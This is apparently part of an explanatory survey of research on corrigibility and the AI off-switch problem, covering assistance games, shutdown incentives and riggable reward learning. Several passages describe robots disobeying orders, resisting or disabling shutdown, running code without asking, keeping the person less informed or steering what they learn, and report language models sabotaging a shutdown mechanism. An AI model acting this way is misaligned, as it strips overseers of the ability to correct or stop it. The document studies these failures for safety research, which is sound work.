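*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives an order at each step and can choose whether to follow it. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats each order as evidence about the person's preferences and then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose the robot has seen two crossings and the owner then orders it to go round the lawn. The order raises the probability of harm to only 0.08, so crossing is still worth 1.21 on average, and a robot that trusts its model will disobey. Over many trips, the robot will learn whether crossing is harmless. If crossing is harmless, an owner with β = 0.25 still orders a detour 38% of the time, so an obedient robot earns an average of 1.24 per trip, compared with 2 for a robot that has learned this. If crossing is harmful,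 the obedient robot loses an average of 0.95 per trip, while the robot that has learned this loses nothing.

Milli and colleagues prove that, with a correct model, a robot that infers a person's preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Obeying every order is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best. When the person is less reliable, the robot eventually gains more from its independence, but this takes longer because the orders contain less information.

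These results depend on the robot having the right model. Suppose its features do not distinguish the lawn from the flower bed. After the robot has crossed the lawn twice, the owner orders it to go round the bed. The robot treats the order as a random mistake and crosses the bed. It does the same the next day, and obeys only on the third day. If crossing the bed is harmful, those two crossings lose 16 units of reward. A robot with a separate feature for the bed, and an independent prior for it, would have obeyed the first order.

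In simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose reward models lacked relevant features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features in their models were more obedient than necessary but still did better than the blindly obedient robot. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few. More orders may not make up for missing features because, as Hadfield-Menell writes in his thesis, a robot with an incomplete model can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

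Milli and colleagues also recommend a simpler estimate, which ignores the prior and picks the reward function that makes the person's orders most probable. They prove that a robot using this estimate follows a person's first order whenever at least one reward function in its model would make that order the best choice. For example, if the prior probability that crossing does harm is 5% and the first order is to go round, the posterior mean still favours crossing. The order is most probable under the reward function that treats crossing as harmful, so a robot using the simpler estimate obeys. When the reward is a weighted sum of features with unrestricted weights, a wrong β doesn't change this robot's actions, because it only rescales the estimate.

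A robot can detect features missing from its reward model by obeying for a trial period and checking, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence. With a good set of features, it nearly always would. Frequent disagreement suggests that the person cares about something outside the model, so the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the performance of robots with missing features without reducing the eventual performance of robots without missing features.

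Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hadfield-Menell for the podcast AXRP, described the off-switch robot's behaviour as "calculated deference" and worried that this deference would fail if the robot's model was wrong. Hadfield-Menell answered that the right approach depends on how well the designers have identified the relevant features. If they have done this well, as may be possible for a self-driving car, the robot can weigh whether to follow each instruction. Otherwise, it should just obey, at least for a long initial period.

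### Building houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games had around ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In it, a person and an AI assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Both receive a reward of 1 for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and −1 for each mistake.

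Laidlaw and colleagues first tried a standard reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Early in training, the assistant mostly learned that placing blocks tends to be a mistake, so it did almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because it may give the assistant a reason to stop the person from building. With this and other changes, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house.

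Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network has four outputs:

- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house
- the person's likely next action
- promising actions for the assistant
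- the total reward to expect from the current position.

The search uses the first two to simulate what would happen after each possible action. This assistant built 27% of the house, and a simulated person working with it had to place or remove 158 blocks instead of 200. It did equally well without the search after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during play.

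The simulated person also had to resemble a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared them with several models. A nearly Boltzmann-rational model finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings were too slow. The best model combined imitation with planning and finished 26%.

They used this model of the person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants based on common ways of training language models. One predicts what the person will do next, as code-completion tools do. The other starts from the same predictions and then learns to imitate an expert human assistant.

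| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or removed by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 90% | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

They did not test full RLHF, because it is hard to judge a single step to the left or a single block in isolation.

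Sixteen people then built houses alone and with each of three assistants, in random order and without knowing which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed the others itself.

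This is a small version of the behaviour that the off-switch game predicts, since the assistant treats a correction as evidence about the goal. But the assistant had no off switch to protect or disable, and a misplaced block was easy to remove. Its training houses also came from the same collection as the test houses, so its prior was good.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would judge the result against a task description hidden from the assistant. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and little to gain from fooling the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also treat conversation as an assistance game, but their assistant, REVOIR, needs no training.

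## When reward uncertainty stops producing deference

The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to defer only if the game's premises hold. Two that are easy to overlook are that the robot makes only one decision and that it can't influence what it learns.

### When there is nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the problem of "fully updated deference", in which a robot avoids being switched off so that it can learn what its owner wants another way and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference therefore depends on the robot's sources of information as well as the accuracy of its beliefs.

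Suppose the robot has seen one crossing of the lawn. Waiting for an owner who answers with β = 0.25 is worth 0.89, while disabling the switch and then finding out for certain whether crossing does harm is worth 1.68. With a perfectly rational owner, the two options are equally good. Once the robot knows whether crossing does harm, waiting has no advantage.

A robot can resist shutdown while it is still uncertain about its goal, if it expects to learn the goal by staying on. Suppose it runs the whole household and considers three goals equally likely. A compromise between them would earn a reward of 4 whichever goal is right. The owner, who knows the goal but is less capable, would earn 6 without the robot, and a robot that knew the goal would earn 9. If the robot could only act now or shut down, it would shut down, because 6 is more than 4. But it can also stay on, watch the owner and act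 on what it learns. If learning is quick, this option is worth nearly 9, so a robot that foresees this will resist shutdown even before it has learned the goal.

If a designer made the uncertainty permanent by giving the robot a model in which human behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the robot would learn nothing from an owner reaching for the off switch and would have no reason to defer.

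Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that a robot with a sound prior and a correct model of its owner will know what the owner wants by the time it stops deferring. Its estimate of 9 is then accurate, and shutting it down would be a mistake. The robot would still agree to shut down if it expected the owner to replace it with a better version that would earn more than 9.

Reward uncertainty can fail to produce deference if the AI's prior leaves out the true goal. The blog essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but if someone tries to switch it off, it can only conclude that it has chosen the wrong colour.

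The two sides largely agree about the mathematics. They disagree about whether designers can write a prior that includes what people want and a model that lets the robot learn it. If designers can do both, the loss of deference does little harm, but otherwise the robot will stop deferring while it is still wrong about what people want.

### A reward function with a wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can stop reward uncertainty from producing deference. In the paper's example, a person gives orders to a robot that is unsure about a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action has a reward of 1. A risky action has a reward of 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

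In one robot out of ten, an error has turned the minus sign into a plus. This robot calculates that the risky action earns either 2 or 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In half of these cases θ is 1 and the person loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. All the other cases together contribute at most 1.45, so the person would do better without the robot.

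An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but it values shutting down at 0 and continuing at 2 or more, so it is sure that continuing is better. The off-switch argument works only if the robot is unsure which is better.

Carey then tries a robot with a built-in rule that it must shut down when ordered. The person first orders the safe action. A correct robot obeys and earns 1. A faulty one starts the risky action, the person orders it to shut down, and it earns 0. The average is 0.9. The table shows what happens under this rule if the robot can also take a route on which the switch doesn't work.

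| Reward for shutting down | What the faulty robot does | Can the person expect a gain? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Avoids the switch | No |
| Very large | Shuts down, but so does the correct robot | No |
| Equal to what it would earn by continuing, if avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Equal to what it would earn by continuing, if avoiding the switch gains a little | Avoids the switch | No |

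The last two rows concern utility indifference, which compensates the robot for shutting down. It works only if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but a robot that could reuse the switch's parts might gain slightly by avoiding it. Exact indifference would leave the robot's choice undefined. If the robot always deferred when indifferent, it would defer at every opportunity and lose its autonomy.

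The natural reply is that the faulty robot shouldn't have been certain of its reward function. Suppose it had assigned a 1% probability to the correct sign and expected 1% of orders to be mistakes. An order to take the safe action, followed by an order to shut down, would raise the probability of the correct sign to 98%. Continuing would then have an expected value of about −48, so the robot would shut down.

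This works for a sign error because a designer can put both signs in the prior. Carey points out that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause the same failure, and that reasoning over every possible world and value function is intractable. Because an off switch is meant for cases where other safeguards have failed, Carey argues that it should depend on one small, verified piece of code. But as the table shows, a robot with the wrong goal may still look for a way round that code.

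### Repeated decisions and costly questions

In the original off-switch game, a robot that shuts down gives up no future opportunities. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds and gives the robot two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds left. Instead of shutting down, it does nothing for the rest of the round and then proposes the second action.

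Suppose the robot in the garden will make 100 trips, and could take a shortcut across either the lawn or the flower bed. It proposes the lawn, and the owner tells it to switch off. There is still a 50% chance that crossing the bed is harmless, in which case the shortcut would earn a reward of 2 on each of the 99 remaining trips. Shutting down earns 0, while staying on and asking about the bed earns 99 on average.

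Freedman and Gleave fix the game by adding a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the robot off. An owner who knows that the bed is harmless would answer "wait". If the owner says "switch off", the robot can infer that neither shortcut is any good, so it gains nothing by staying on.

The repair works only if the owner never confuses the two answers. If the owner says "switch off" instead of "wait" 5% of the time, then after hearing "switch off" the robot still gives the bed about a 5% chance of being harmless. Staying on to ask about it is worth up to 9, so the robot ignores the order. If asking questions has no downside for the robot, even a tiny chance of a mistake makes it ignore the order.

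Mistakes are also more likely in a long game, because people find it hard to judge a plan with many steps. Freedman and Gleave suggest approving only plans in which the robot asks before each small action. One commenter on the post objects that small actions can be hard to judge too, since a person asked to approve single bits sent over an internet connection would have little idea of their consequences.

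Frequent questions also take up the owner's time. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. A robot that tries to save the owner's time will sometimes act without asking.

In the lawn example, repetition makes the first question more valuable and later ones worthless. After three crossings, an error-free answer is worth only 0.06 for a single trip but about 5.6 over 100 trips, because the robot can use it every time. If asking reduces the robot's reward by less than this 100-trip value, it should ask once and never again. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated interaction for future work.

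Freedman and Gleave find these failures partly reassuring, because their disobedient robots typically pause or ask about something else and are unlikely to carry out the action that the person has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown) as a matter of degree. The commenter doubts that this is enough, because a person can correct the robot's beliefs about the goal but not the method it uses to form them. Carey's faulty robot would need its method corrected.

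### When each side has private information

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber and colleagues, models a person and an assistant who each know something relevant to the decision that the other doesn't. Both are rational and want the same outcome, and asking carries no penalty. Even so, the assistant sometimes does better by not asking.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

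| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, its question reveals nothing about the code. A person with version 1.0 expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a person with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The overall average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The person then knows that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and agrees only if the version is 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the person in two of the four cases, and in one of those two it runs code that a fully informed person would have stopped.

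The assistant can fix this by telling the person which code it has. If it also always asks, the person can make the right choice every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. It is also optimal if the person already knows everything the assistant knows.

Partly remedying the person's lack of information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If the person knows the full number, always asking would average 1.17, but the better information also makes possible the best plan, which averages 1.33 and runs one type of code without asking.

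More communication can have the same effect. The next table adapts Garber and colleagues' example. The assistant knows which of three programs it has, the person knows which of four machines the program will run on, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Payoff from running the program | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 15 | −30 | −3 |
| Machine 2 | −30 | 15 | −3 |
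| Machine 3 | −30 | −30 | 4 |
| Machine 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The best plan depends on how many different messages the assistant can send with its question.

- With one message, the assistant should always ask. The person agrees only on machine 4, for an average of 7.50. Running program C without asking would lower this to 7.33.
- With two messages, the assistant should use them for A and B and run C without asking, for an average of 9.83. If it also asked about C, it would have to reuse a message, and the average would be 9.75.
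- With three messages, it can name every program and should always ask again, for an average of 10.33.

In the published version, the payoff for program C on machine 3 is 3. With two messages, always asking then does exactly as well as running C without asking, so the example doesn't quite prove the claim. Raising the payoff to 4 fixes the example.

Bypassing the person isn't harmful in these games, because the best plan maximises the person's own payoff. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. If it leaves something out, the assistant is avoiding oversight in pursuit of an incomplete goal. They also consider a person who doesn't ask why the assistant is deferring. Giving this person more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep the person less informed.

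### When the robot can steer the evidence

A robot that acts while it is still learning may influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so a child who learns the banker's reward function gets a reward of 10, and one who learns the doctor's gets 1. What the child should do depends on how the parents would answer.

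| Parents' answers | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|
| Both would say "banker" or both would say "doctor" | None |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the career |

In the last case the child asks the mother and earns 10. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning process "riggable". A process is unriggable if the average reward function that the agent expects to learn,

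Σ P(h | π) E[R | h],

is the same for every policy π. The sum runs over the possible histories h of actions and observations.

An agent with a riggable process may take an action that is worse under every reward function. Suppose the father is in the room and phoning the mother costs 1. Phoning lowers the banker's reward from 10 to 9 and the doctor's from 1 to 0. The child phones anyway, because a reward of 9 as a banker is better than a reward of 1 as a doctor.

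Unriggable processes can still go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and normally it gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets a reward when its opponent wins. The chance of a reward for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

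To rule this out, the process has to be "uninfluenceable", meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. This holds in the first row of the table, where the parents agree. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse is true in expectation if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy.

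Bayesian IRL is uninfluenceable if the robot correctly models its effect on the owner. Suppose the owner crosses the lawn once, and the robot then blocks the path round it, so the owner has to cross again. A correct likelihood gives the forced crossing a probability of 1 whether the lawn is harmless or not, so the probability of harm stays at 0.16. A robot that treats the forced crossing as a free choice would lower that probability to 0.035 and raise its estimate of the value of crossing from 0.39 to 1.65. If it also evaluates its plans by the rewards it expects to learn, it has a reason to block the path.

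### Deference without reward uncertainty

Some proposals make the robot defer for reasons that don't depend on what it has left to learn. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives it five objectives in order of priority:

1. wait for approval
2. keep the off switch working
3. tell the truth
4. avoid irreversible effects
5. do the task.

The robot maximises a sum of its objectives, weighted so that lower objectives cannot outweigh higher ones. For tasks with rewards between −8 and 8, weights of 35, 19, 18, 17 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. The first objective scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting, so waiting has an advantage of 70. Truthfulness, reversibility and the task can together favour acting by at most 36 + 17 + 16 = 69. The objective of keeping the switch working cannot favour acting, because waiting leaves the switch working. The robot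 therefore waits however sure it is about the lawn, and it also waits in the partially observable game, whatever each side knows.

This robot asks before every action, even after a thousand crossings, and loses reward whenever the owner wrongly refuses. Nayebi also proves that a corrigible robot isn't necessarily beneficial, because a careless person may approve harmful actions. The robot is guaranteed to be beneficial only if the person stops it whenever stopping has the higher expected value, and if shutting down at the start of the task does no harm on average.

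Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds and to objectives that the robot has learned only approximately, but the stated conditions are very restrictive. Every safety margin must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is larger than the sum of the first four weights. One of the margins is no larger than the fourth weight, the smallest of these four, so B is more than four times that margin. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. Such an agent would value a reward two steps away at less than 1.3% of the same reward received immediately.

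The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. It would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. It could then care about doing its task well without caring how long it keeps running.

Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between tea and coffee will choose the tea if it comes with a biscuit. If the agent can't rank the two drinks, it may still be unable to rank them after the biscuit is added. Utility indifference failed in Carey's last example because avoiding the switch brought a small bonus. An agent with incomplete preferences could ignore that bonus, since avoiding the switch also changes when it shuts down. Thornley's proposal gives up the standard assumption that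 an agent can rank all outcomes by a single utility. The agent would also have no reason to try to prevent an accidental shutdown, even if its owner would want it to.

Thornley's proposal responds to theorems about agents with ordinary preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises the theorems as showing that an agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

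*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions an assumption behind such theorems, that the agent cares whether it tries to manipulate the shutdown button only because of the effects. If a person has asked it to shut down, an agent that respects human preferences will care whether it obeys or tries to avoid the order. This restores a reason to obey, but only if the agent already gives human preferences enough weight. Carey's faulty robot follows a wrong account of those preferences, so it might have no such reason.

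Benavoli and colleagues keep uncertainty about the reward but also allow the person's preferences to be incomplete. An owner who can't compare a quicker delivery with a perfect lawn may answer differently each time they have to choose. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat these answers as mistakes and become less willing to defer. If the owner can say that the options aren't comparable, the robot can learn several utility functions instead of one noisy one.

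The second addition by Benavoli and colleagues ranks obedience to a shutdown order above everything else, so no amount of task reward can outweigh it. If the robot instead adds a fixed value for shutting down to the value of its task, it can't be both useful and safe to switch off. With a task worth 2, a shutdown value of 3 makes it seek shutdown and a value of 1 makes it resist. The value of shutting down therefore has to depend on whether the person has ordered it.

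In an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which should take precedence over the user's messages. So a written order of priority is not enough unless training makes the model follow it.

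Absolute priority also rules out sensible compromises. If the robot applies the ranking to expected values, it will accept any loss in its task to slightly reduce the chance of disobeying a shutdown order. The robot in the garden might never deliver the shopping, because it could always keep checking whether anyone had told it to stop.
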